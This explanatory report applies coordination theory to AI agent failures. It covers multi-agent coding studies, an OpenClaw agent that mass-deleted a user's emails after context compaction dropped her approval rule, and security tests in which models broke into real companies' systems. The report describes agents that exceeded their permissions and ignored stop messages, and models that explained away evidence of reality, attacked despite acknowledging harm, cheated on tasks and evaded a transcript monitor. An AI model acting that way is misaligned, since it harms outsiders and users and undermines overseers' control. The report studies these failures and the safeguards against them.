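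Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both models from 2025, succeeded on 25% of the tasks. A single agent given both assignments succeeded about twice as often. The paired agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but their success rate was not statistically significantly higher than that of agents that could not communicate.

The messages helped agents avoid collisions between their changes by telling each other which lines they were editing. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of the runs ended in a collision, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But two agents can divide up the lines without overlap and still write code that does not work together. In one case, they agreed on the line numbers but never discussed what values their code should use.

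Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed attempts to find out why they had failed.

| Cause | Share of failures | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations | 42% | One agent clearly said what it was doing, and the other carried on as if it were not |
| Broken commitments | 32% | An agent did not do what it had promised |
| Poor communication | 26% | For example, one agent asked which approach the other preferred and got no answer |

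The 42% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 50 cases (95% confidence interval about 29% to 56%), and it depends on how the researchers interpreted each conversation.

One failure from the largest group resembles the breakdown. Agent A said that it would change a file and call a function that agent B was writing. B told A where in the file it would put its own code, and had reason to think that A would allow for it. A then proceeded as if B's code would not exist, and the merged program failed. The software had put B's message directly into A's next prompt, so the message had reached the lower rungs of the joint action ladder, but A did not act on it. A also raised no objection that might have warned B.

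In the script's terms, B here is the partner with the false belief. The script doesn't fit perfectly because the other agent, unlike Dave, had the information but didn't use it. The unanswered question in the last row of the table is an ordinary gap, since the agent that asked it could tell that it had received no answer.

Newer models have the same difficulty. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 pairs of programming requests that could have come from two developers who had never spoken. Some pairs were complementary, so the two pieces of code had to fit together. Other pairs called for incompatible edits to the same code, although a programmer who knew about both requests could satisfy them.

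| Type of task | One agent with both requests | Two agents unaware of each other |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary | 86% | 57% |
| Conflicting | 62% | 16% |

These agents could not have experienced this breakdown, because neither had any belief about the other. The tests in which agents knew they had a partner are more revealing. Telling an agent that another one was at work made no significant difference, and letting the agents exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents usually wrote about the right subjects, but some read their messages too late or not at all, and others agreed on a design and did not follow it. The researchers chose tasks in which separate solutions would fail, so the 16% does not describe ordinary programming.

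*CoCoBench* (2026) reports a similar result for simulated physical tasks. Four models succeeded 48.0% of the time on average when a single planner received every agent's observations. With separate planners, the average was 39.6% when they could exchange messages and 36.7% when they could not, so messages recovered only about a quarter of the loss from not pooling observations.

Some of the loss may come from habits that instructions can change. In *PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026), pairs of agents using GPT-4o, an even older model than GPT-4.1, worked on puzzles in which each agent had different information or tools. The pairs solved 60.5% of 400 puzzles, often failing because they repeated an approach that had not worked. With added instructions about their most common failures, including not verifying, they solved 70.5% of another 200. The agents in *CooperBench* occasionally did well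 without added instructions, when both explicitly confirmed who would do what.

### Why a shared display is not yet common ground

If partners lose accuracy when they cannot see each other's work, an obvious remedy is to show everyone the same display. Klein and colleagues describe a brigade commander who had such a display and radioed a staff member to check that the staff member had seen an event on it.

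The commander had reason to call even though both men could see the event on their screens. He could not tell from his own screen whether the staff member was looking at his, or had noticed the event among everything else on it. The display was therefore not the kind of basis that David Lewis's version of common ground requires, because neither man could learn from it that the other had the information. They could learn that from a short exchange over the radio.

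The Lego directors had more than a shared picture to guide them. Clark and Krych studied film of eight pairs and found 332 moments when a builder held her hands still. In about 40% of them she was holding a block just above where she thought it belonged, in effect asking whether it went there. Directors treated nearly all the builders' deliberate gestures of this kind as questions and answered them, sometimes by changing an instruction halfway through. The builders relied on knowing that the director could see the block. A snapshot sent after each move, as in the puzzle with GPT-4.1, doesn't allow such a question before the piece is placed.

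Partners can also see the same work but lack a common way to talk about it. In their second experiment, Gergle and colleagues rotated and flipped the Helper's view of the board, along with the target pattern. The Helper could still tell whether a piece was in the right place, but "to the left" no longer meant the same thing to both partners. Average time per puzzle rose from 37 seconds to 86. One Helper resorted to saying "circle round back the other way" and then "keep going" seven times in a row until the piece arrived.

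Designers don't have to reproduce everything a partner can see for a shared view to help. In the third experiment, the average time fell from 92 seconds with no view to 68 with a window the size of a single piece and 55 with the full board, so the small window gave about two-thirds of the benefit. When the window automatically followed the Worker's cursor, it was especially helpful for the tartan pieces, because it showed the Helper which piece the Worker had picked up.

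A view is also of little use to someone who cannot interpret it. *Repair as Representational Work* (Sato, 2026) collects 18 public accounts by people who had built software with AI. One woman with no programming experience could see all of the model's work, but she rebuilt her project three times because she could not read the code well enough to find what had broken. In another account, the founder of a company that makes software for sketching screen layouts failed to get the design he wanted with six written prompts. He then attached a sketch and got a satisfactory result within two more prompts. The sketch let him show the model what he meant, and he could judge the result by looking at it. Both accounts are personal recollections, so they illustrate the difference but do not measure it.

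Coding agents face a version of the commander's problem when they edit the same live copy of a program. In *AgentRoom* (2026), a shared workspace showed every agent's changes and kept the text identical for all of them. With the workspace alone, the agents would "converge on bytes but not on intent". They did better when they could also claim files, announce their progress and look up what the others were doing. Another language model did most of the grading, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

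## The inbox deletions: an AI agent that lost an instruction

The agents in these experiments worked on puzzles and copies of programs. In February 2026, an agent with access to a woman's real email began deleting messages, although she had told it to wait for her approval.

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. She was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model act through a person's email, calendar and other accounts. She described the incident in posts on X, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog with a description of her screenshot.

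For weeks the agent had worked well on what Yue called her "toy inbox", a small mailbox for testing. She then gave it her real one and asked it to "check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete", adding, "don't action until I tell you to."

Instead, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported, the agent started mass-deleting her messages. Its commands appeared in the chat on her phone, some with comments. One command, with the comment "Nuclear option", was meant to trash everything from before 15 February that was not on the agent's keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but more commands followed. She stopped the agent by running to the Mac mini, the desktop computer that hosted it, and killing its processes.

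Accounts differ on how much she lost. Her posts give no number. The agent wrote in a later message, which she shared, that it had trashed and archived "hundreds of emails"; the message appears in *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* (The Daily Star). *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (TechBriefly, 2026) puts the figure at more than 200, and *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (IBTimes UK) puts it in the thousands. Ahmed's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Fortune, 2026) quotes a researcher who told a conference that the agent had deleted "her entire inbox". *Incident 1542* (AI Incident Database, 2026) records only an attempt to delete. "Hundreds" has the best support, though it comes from the agent and includes emails that were archived rather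 than deleted.

Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction.

### How compaction removes an instruction

A language model works only from the text it receives each time it runs. To continue a long task, the software around it has to resend the history at every step, including the user's messages, the model's replies and the contents of any emails the model has opened. This history must fit into the context window, which is the most text the model can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

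When the history grows too long, the software uses a model to summarise it, discards the original and continues from the summary, a process called context compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) warns that whatever the summary leaves out "no longer reaches the LLM" for the rest of the session.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, re-created Yue's task with a mailbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens in all. Their agent read up to 25 emails at a time, and the software compacted its context once it passed 100,000 tokens. With those sizes, and ignoring the agent's own messages, the process runs roughly like this:

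| Step | What happens | Tokens in context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks for suggestions and tells the agent to wait | A few hundred |
| 2 | The agent reads 11 pages of emails | 94,000 |
| 3 | The twelfth page takes it past the limit | 102,000 |
| 4 | The model writes a summary, and the software discards everything else | 600 |
| 5 | The agent reads the remaining 160 emails | 55,000 |

The instruction to wait takes up about ten of the 102,000 tokens in the third step. The agent could not continue if the summary left out the goal or the progress so far, but it can continue without the instruction to wait. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that models drop such rules from summaries because an agent can continue without them, even though it needs them to continue correctly.

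### Why neither side notices

After compaction, Yue could still have scrolled up and seen her instruction in the chat, because compaction changes what the software sends to the model but not the messages on the user's screen.

The agent had nothing to check the summary against, and a summary that leaves out a rule shows no sign that the rule is missing. In one of Wang and colleagues' sessions, the summary turned a request for suggestions into the task of deleting promotional and spam emails. The summary made complete sense, and the agent deleted ten messages.

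The agent's work usually doesn't reveal the loss either. Salle and colleagues tested agents on long research and programming tasks and forced compaction at different points. Rules disappeared from the summaries, but the two models with the largest context windows scored about the same whether the software compacted their history often or rarely. A user watching such an agent would therefore see steady progress.

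### The test inbox and the script

If Yue's explanation is right, the case fits most of the four-step script, with Yue as A, the agent as B, and the need for her approval as the missing knowledge. Her belief that the agent knew it needed her approval was true when she formed it and became false when the software discarded the instruction, like the pilot's belief about the altitude limits. The agent then had no sign that it was supposed to wait, so it did not ask whether it could delete anything.

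The fourth step fits less well. Nothing in her posts suggests that she took a lack of questions as confirmation. She later called herself "overconfident" because the arrangement had worked for weeks in the test inbox.

Those weeks were good evidence that the model understood the instruction, but very poor evidence that it would still have the instruction after compaction. An agent that loses instructions during compaction will still follow them in an inbox too small to trigger compaction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Yue began 80% sure the agent would follow her instruction in a full inbox. Reliable and unreliable agents would both pass every test on the small inbox, so after 20 successes she should still have been 80% sure.

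She told another user that before the incident she had gone through the agent's instruction files and deleted every "be proactive" line she could find. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she thought she might have missed something and had not worked that part out. A leftover line of that kind could have encouraged the agent to act, which complicates her explanation.

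The agent's answer afterwards doesn't settle whether it had lost the instruction. When Yue asked whether it remembered being told not to act without approval, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Taken literally, this also conflicts with her account, because it means the agent still had the instruction and disobeyed it. But her question contained the instruction, so a model that had lost it could have given the same answer. Asking the agent what instructions it was working under, without naming any, would have been a better test. The summary itself would be better evidence still, but none of these accounts quotes it.

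Compaction does not explain why the stop messages failed, because Yue had only just sent them. In terms of the joint action ladder, she knew that they had gone out and that the agent was still deleting, but she could not tell whether the model had received them before it issued its next command. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that other users told her OpenClaw has a built-in response to a message containing only "stop". If so, her longer messages may have gone to the model as ordinary conversation.

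### How often agents lose instructions

In their re-creation, Wang and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They ran 20 sessions up to the point of compaction, then continued each one five times with prompts such as "Keep going", none of which authorised a deletion.

| Condition | Sessions with an unapproved deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
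| After compaction, with the instruction repeated | 13 of 100 |

The instruction survived in only 5 of the 20 summaries, which were used for 25 of the 100 continuations. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 continuations without the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 with it (8%). This supports Yue's explanation, since losing the instruction made deletions much more common. Even without the instruction, though, the agent often deleted no emails. The percentages are rough because there were only 20 summaries.

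In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine rules, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company or a $100 spending limit. No model broke a rule that was still in the conversation. The table compares how the models behaved after one compaction with how they behaved when nobody had given them the rule.

| Model | Broke the rule after compaction | Did the same thing when never given the rule |
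|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59% | 37% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 41% | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 33% |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 4% | 63% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 44% |
| Average | 30% | 47% |

Each figure comes from 27 trials, so small differences between models mean little, but the overall pattern is clearer. Chen had three other models judge whether the rule had survived in 81 of the summaries, and used the majority verdict. Agents broke the rule 40% of the time when it had not survived in the summary, and never when it had.

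Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of trials when working from its own summaries, but in 53% when working from DeepSeek's. A model that reliably follows rules is therefore little protection if something else removes the rule before it acts. Models were also more likely to break arbitrary company rules than to do things they would refuse even without a rule, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. An instruction like Yue's is closer to an arbitrary company rule, because deleting old newsletters is normally helpful.

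These tests involve a single compaction, but a long task can need many. Salle and colleagues gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. Although the prompt explicitly asked the models to keep constraints, the first summary left out about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth about two. Once a summary has lost a rule, later summaries have nothing to restore it from. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

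In that study, the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so the missing rules cannot explain why they began. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may instead explain why the rules were missing, because an agent already breaking a rule has little incentive to write it down.

Estimates of the overall loss depend heavily on the test. Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into long conversations, many of them stitched together from shorter ones on similar topics, and found that only 17% survived on average. In 44 real programming sessions, Salle and colleagues found that 81% survived. The second figure is the better guide to everyday use of coding agents, but the rate varied greatly with the kind of instruction. Summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build and 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a lost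 requirement from the files it has already written, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

An instruction's position in the conversation also affects whether the summary keeps it. In one set of Wang and colleagues' tests with conversations of 100,000 tokens, the summary kept 36% of instructions from the beginning, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end. Yue gave her instruction before the agent read the inbox, which was the natural time to give it, but early instructions were the most likely to be lost in those tests.

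Agents can also stop following prohibitions without any compaction. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tracked compliance as conversations grew longer. In the worst model, Mistral Large 3, compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at the fifth turn to 20% at the twenty-fifth, while the model still did everything it was required to do. Each reply that includes a required phrase adds another example of the rule to the conversation, but obeying a prohibition leaves nothing in the text to reinforce it.

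### Keeping the instruction in force

The most direct remedy is to keep standing instructions separate from the summary. Chen had the software copy the rule back into the context after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens and eliminated violations in all seven models.

The rule has to be stored somewhere that compaction does not alter. In a smaller test with three models, violations did not rise when the rule was in the system message, a block of text that the software sent unchanged every time. They rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was an ordinary user instruction and by 45 when it was a memory entry that had become part of the conversation. After the incident, Yue's agent wrote her rule into its memory file. Tom's Hardware says the contents of this file effectively survive compaction. If that is right, the file should help.

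Chen knew in advance which sentence to protect, but users seldom label their lasting instructions. Wang and colleagues therefore had a small language model read each user message and add any lasting instruction to a separate list, which the software attached to every summary. The model caught more than 90% of these instructions, and compliance on test questions with two possible answers rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The model was least reliable with limits on what an agent may do, such as Yue's instruction, and caught 88% of them.

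Keeping a full copy of the old conversation on disk is less promising. Salle and colleagues tried this and found that agents did their tasks no better. An agent with no sign that a rule is missing also has little reason to look for it there.

An instruction may not be enough even when the agent still has it, as in the 13 sessions where the agent deleted emails after a reminder. In one of them, the agent wrote its own approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. Software that held every deletion until the user pressed a button would have stopped both deletions, even if the model had forgotten the instruction. Yue had asked only for suggestions, so the agent needed permission only to read the inbox.

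Software enforcement covers only the actions that someone thought to list, so an agent that can run any command on a computer may find another way to delete a file or an email. People who have to approve hundreds of harmless actions may also stop reading the requests. For an irreversible action that the agent seldom needs, neither problem outweighs the protection.

The agent could also restate the rules it is working under. The software would have to require this, because language models seldom check their understanding unprompted. An agent that has lost a rule may also have no reason to mention it, just as Veronica, who sent Dave the slides, had no reason to mention the detail that would have exposed her mistake. Required restatement could work well, because Yue would probably have noticed if a list of her agent's instructions had left out the one about approval. It also gives a rule another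 chance of surviving compaction, as Wang and colleagues found with some coding agents that repeated an instruction as they worked.

Getting the user to read the list would be difficult. At the lowest threshold Salle and colleagues tested, the GPT models compacted between 15 and 28 times per run on average, and few people would study that many lists. A single restatement just before the first deletion would take the user less effort and come when an omission mattered most.

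### When a record outlives its meaning

If an instruction is protected from compaction, an agent may keep following it after it no longer applies. Suppose Yue had reviewed the agent's suggestions and told it to go ahead. Her original instruction would still be on the protected list, and the agent would have to work out whether her approval covered only those emails or lifted the instruction for good. Wang and colleagues' method adds instructions to the list and screens out duplicates, but has no step for removing instructions that have been lifted.

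Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, examine this problem in longer projects. They use "coordination continuity" to mean how well collaborators maintain a workable basis for acting together as the work changes. Their evidence comes from a scientific team, a machine learning team and their own group at Microsoft Research, which keeps its goals, plans and meeting transcripts in a shared repository for people and agents.

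In their own group, agents checked the written goals first. The goals often stayed the same when people changed their minds in meetings, so an agent could faithfully follow a goal the team had moved on from. The repository also held the meeting transcripts, but there were 186 of them, and it was hard to tell which sources an agent was using.

This can lead to the same breakdown as a lost instruction. A researcher who was at the meeting may assume that the agent knows about the change, since the transcript is in the repository. The agent already has a clear goal, so it has no reason to ask for a newer one. Unlike Yue's agent, which had lost an instruction, this one still has its instruction but doesn't know that it no longer applies.

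Lindley and colleagues describe how such differences arise and how teams correct them as a cycle:

1. **Build.** The participants establish enough shared understanding to act. In the scientific team, an agent asked structured questions one at a time, and one question drew three different answers from three people.
2. **Act.** They use what they have agreed, which changes the situation. Lindley's group used a written goal to produce a plan for a meeting, and the plan to produce a presentation.
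3. **Drift.** Their interpretations move apart. Members of the machine learning team believed that they shared an objective while they differed over priorities and next steps, and often found out only at the next meeting.
4. **Rebuild.** They renew their basis for acting. They need not agree about everything, as long as they understand one another well enough to take the next step.

The stages can overlap, and drift does not always need correcting. Lindley and colleagues want systems to prompt people to rebuild common ground at "consequential moments", when someone is about to rely on a record that may be out of date and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. The same timing would suit an agent about to empty an inbox, whether its instruction had disappeared or become unclear.

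The proposal is plausible but untested. Lindley and colleagues developed the framework from the three cases, so those cases cannot also confirm it. One of the cases is also their own workplace. They say nobody has yet applied the framework prospectively. A trial would have to show that software can recognise a consequential moment early enough to interrupt the agent, without interrupting so often that people stop paying attention.

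## The security tests that reached real systems

Yue knew about an instruction that her agent had lost. In a group of security tests that came to light in the summer of 2026, the testers and the AI models both wrongly believed that the models had no internet access.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analysed the tests in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests as "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but did not specify which systems were off limits. Anthropic had reported in its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), that a misunderstanding between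 Anthropic and Irregular had left the environment open to the internet without either of them knowing.

In seven runs, four different models found the open connection and went on to enter real organisations' systems.

| Model | How it treated signs that the systems were real | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It took the outside systems for part of the exercise and hardly ever considered that they might be unrelated | It used up its budget |
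| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It recognised that a company was real, but assumed that the exercise included it | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it lost access to the company's system |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It described most of them as features of an elaborate simulation | The session timed out |
| An internal research model | It tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was in a complete copy | It recognised a real company and stopped attacking it |

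None of the models alerted the testers. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed a different problem, in which its models had broken out of a sealed test environment. This led Anthropic to start searching its own records two days later, and it found three of the cases within a day. The earliest of these dated from April, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. The search missed the Opus 4.6 case from January, which turned up in August while staff were assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

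### A false belief that both sides shared

This case does not fit the first step of the four-step script. Nobody knew that the connection was open, so the testers (A) could not have assumed that the models (B) knew this.

Common ground can include mere assumptions. The testers had stated that there was no internet access and the models had read this, so they shared the assumption about as fully as a person and a model can share anything. Grounding had succeeded, but the assumption it established was false.

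The models' and testers' beliefs could begin to differ only when the models found evidence that the testers had not seen. What happened after that roughly corresponds to the later steps of the script.

| The script | The security tests |
|---|---|
| A believes that B has some knowledge | No counterpart, because A and B share a false belief |
| B lacks it and does not know that he is supposed to have it | B meets evidence against the shared belief and explains it away |
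| B therefore does not ask for it | B does not report the evidence |
| A takes the lack of a request as confirmation | A hears nothing and carries on as if the belief were true |

Anthropic does not describe the incidents as a breakdown of common ground; that is this report's interpretation. The last row is the weakest part of the comparison, because no source says that the testers noticed the silence and were reassured by it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk tests live but generally only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. The testers may not have been checking for reports at all. Even so, they kept running tests for months as though somebody would have told them if the environment was open.

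Part of the communication failure was therefore on the receiving side. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that if the internet was real, its plan would be a real attack and not acceptable. Nobody read this at the time, so the message did not reach even the first rung of the joint action ladder.

The Opus 4.6 version came closest to doing what the Basic Compact requires of a partner who wants to leave. It accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that it could no longer complete the task, and tried to end the run with a command. A second configuration error stopped the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it turned to other people's systems. It was reporting that the task was impossible and had not mentioned an open connection, but a working command would have ended the run before the harm began.

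The Opus 4.7 runs suggest a different reading, in which the missing knowledge was that real companies were off limits. The testers would have considered this too obvious to mention, if they thought of it at all. The model did not have this information and did not check. Only 1.5% of Anthropic's replays of key moments from the run included any question about who owned the system or whether the model had permission. This reading comes closer to the original script, although testers who believed the environment was sealed may never have formed any belief about what the model would do outside it.

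### How the models explained the evidence away

Mythos 5 explained signs of the real internet as realistic details of the exercise, much as Paul explained Don's odd behaviour as resentment. When strangers' computers ran software the model had released, it assumed they were scripted actors in the exercise.

Anthropic showed each piece of information the model had received to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the conversation. The fresh copies judged that 79% of them probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly described only 1% as real and 72% as part of the simulation. It hadn't addressed whether the other 27% were real.

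That comparison somewhat overstates the bias. The fresh copies had not read a prompt telling them that they were in a simulation, and someone who has been told this should demand more evidence before concluding otherwise. But the demand has a limit, because weak signs add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the systems are real, and that each new sign is only twice as likely on the real internet as in a good simulation. If the signs are independent, its estimate should rise like this:

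| Signs so far | Chance that the systems are real |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 98% |

Signs that come through one connection are not fully independent, so the real rise would be slower. A model that dismisses each sign separately and returns to 5% will never get past 10%, however many signs it encounters.

Mythos 5's estimate seems to have moved in the wrong direction. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. It had seen much more evidence by the time it carried out the plan, but it almost never acknowledged the possibility then.

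The internal research model examined the question more carefully, but it was also biased. It described 31% of the evidence from its own tests as signs of a real system, while fresh copies of the model described 66% that way. When Anthropic asked whether it had been treating the evidence unevenly, it at least partly agreed every time.

It is harder to say whether Mythos 5 privately doubted its own account. It admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words sometimes produced "this is real" while the model was writing that everything was simulated. Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence because the tools can produce false readings. The question matters for the comparison with the script because, if the model had doubts and did not express them,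 it was less like Dave, who had never heard of the handouts, and more like a colleague who keeps quiet about a problem.

### Does a simulated setting weaken the reason to speak up?

A partner who has been told that a setting is simulated has some reason to overlook oddities, because good exercises contain realistic details and a participant who questioned all of them would never finish. Anthropic argued in July that a realistic-looking target would not be clear evidence that a system was real.

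The rule is to check a possible misunderstanding when *p* × *L* > *c*. Being told that the setting is simulated lowers *p*, the chance that something is wrong. It does not lower *L*, the loss if something is wrong, because an attack on a real company does the same damage whatever the prompt said. A model that treats *L* as zero because "this is only a simulation" has assumed what it should be checking.

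In one of Anthropic's follow-up conversations, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%, or less. Suppose a question would have taken an hour of the testers' time, and an attack on a real company would take 500 hours to repair. The expected loss from going ahead is 25 hours at 5% and 5 hours at 1%. Both are more than the hour needed for a question, so on these invented figures the model should have asked.

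The cost of asking, *c*, was probably higher than it looks, because no human took part once a run had started, and a model would have had to stop work to get an answer. Training may also have made models less likely to stop or ask. The final version of Mythos 5 had been penalised in training for asking unnecessary clarifying questions, and had missed some training that rewards a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Many training tasks are simulations, and Anthropic suspects that this inclines its models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

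The false statement about the internet cannot be the whole explanation. Opus 4.7 had identified the company it was dealing with as real, and the Opus 4.6 version never described its surroundings as simulated. Something similar happened in tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, where the testers had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs there, affecting real people and organisations. The model described the people it was targeting as simulated.

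The AISI case matches the first half of the script better than Anthropic's cases do. The testers knew that the people on the internet were real and had no reason to expect the model to think otherwise. But they did not rely on the model to report problems. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

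### Misunderstanding or misconduct?

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. By September it had changed its mind, saying that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. It still found no sign that the models had pursued goals of their own or tried to hide what they were doing.

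The evidence for recklessness comes mainly from replays in which Anthropic changed what Mythos 5 saw. When Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which the model said the internet was or might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet it still went outside the test environment about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from taking the original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

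Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found a similar gap in the AISI case, using simulated responses so that nobody could be harmed. They edited the summary from which the model resumed its work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that its target was a real person with no part in the test. After about four of these, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every trial. Even when they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 trials. Five of the other six models they tested also often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would do harm.

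These results limit how much of the model's behaviour a coordination failure can excuse. Someone who acts wrongly because of a misunderstanding should change course on learning the truth, or at least slow down when the truth looks likely, and Mythos 5 often did neither. The testers were responsible for the original error, but that error did not justify harming outsiders who had agreed to nothing.

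The coordination account does explain how the error lasted from January to July. Only the models could see the evidence, and the testers had no reliable way to hear about it. If the Basic Compact's duty of repair were extended to false premises that both partners share, whichever partner first found serious evidence against such a premise would have to report it, even if that partner still thought the premise was probably true. As with the flight computer, developers and testers would have to build this duty in, through training and a working channel for reports.

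The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* places more of the responsibility on the testers. It notes that one outside partner had built all four of Anthropic's tests, and calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. The article is right about the open connection, but it does not explain why models behaved so differently when Anthropic placed them at the same point in the same transcript. In replays from the moment Mythos 5 committed to its plan, that model held back about 23% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 held back every time.

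### What the testers changed

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and, in August, published practices it now follows and asks outside partners to adopt when they test unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Before every evaluation, testers must verify that the environment is sealed. They should also confirm that the task can be solved, since a model given an impossible task tends to look elsewhere for a solution. During the test, a monitor given the permitted scope should end any run that goes beyond it and alert a person.

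The practices also change how testers word their prompts. A prompt should say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". This matters most when the testers are wrong about access, because a model that was told it has none can conclude that any connection it finds must be fake. An instruction not to access the internet applies whether or not the connection is real.

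Even a clear instruction can become less effective within a few steps. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope just before Mythos 5's next move, the model stopped 90% of the time. When the reminder came three moves earlier, the model stopped 40% of the time, even though it could still read the reminder, unlike Yue's instruction.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests as well. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how, by October, the institute had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed how it designs them. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, similarly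 warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and tells organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures.

The false premise can affect a monitor as well as the model it is watching. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reads transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's output describes the situation as a simulation.

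The developers have done less about what a model should do when the premise of its task looks false. Anthropic's practices include an explicit instruction to stop and report, but only for a preliminary check in which the model tries to escape from the environment under close supervision. For the test itself, Anthropic relies on the monitor.

The other approach is training, and Anthropic has expanded the set of tasks that reward a model for accepting that something legitimately blocks its way. It left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now calls that a mistake. A version trained on more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

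Anthropic also added a test to its pre-release checks that can be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after saying that the setting was simulated, which it was, so their figures may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

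Giving a model a way to end the task may help more than another warning. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with one addition to its instructions, a command that would end the task without penalty if the model gave a valid reason to think the environment had failed. The model used the command within four turns every time when the replay started from the point where its target disappeared. It did so within ten turns only 40% of the time when the replay started from the later point where it had been debating whether the internet was real.
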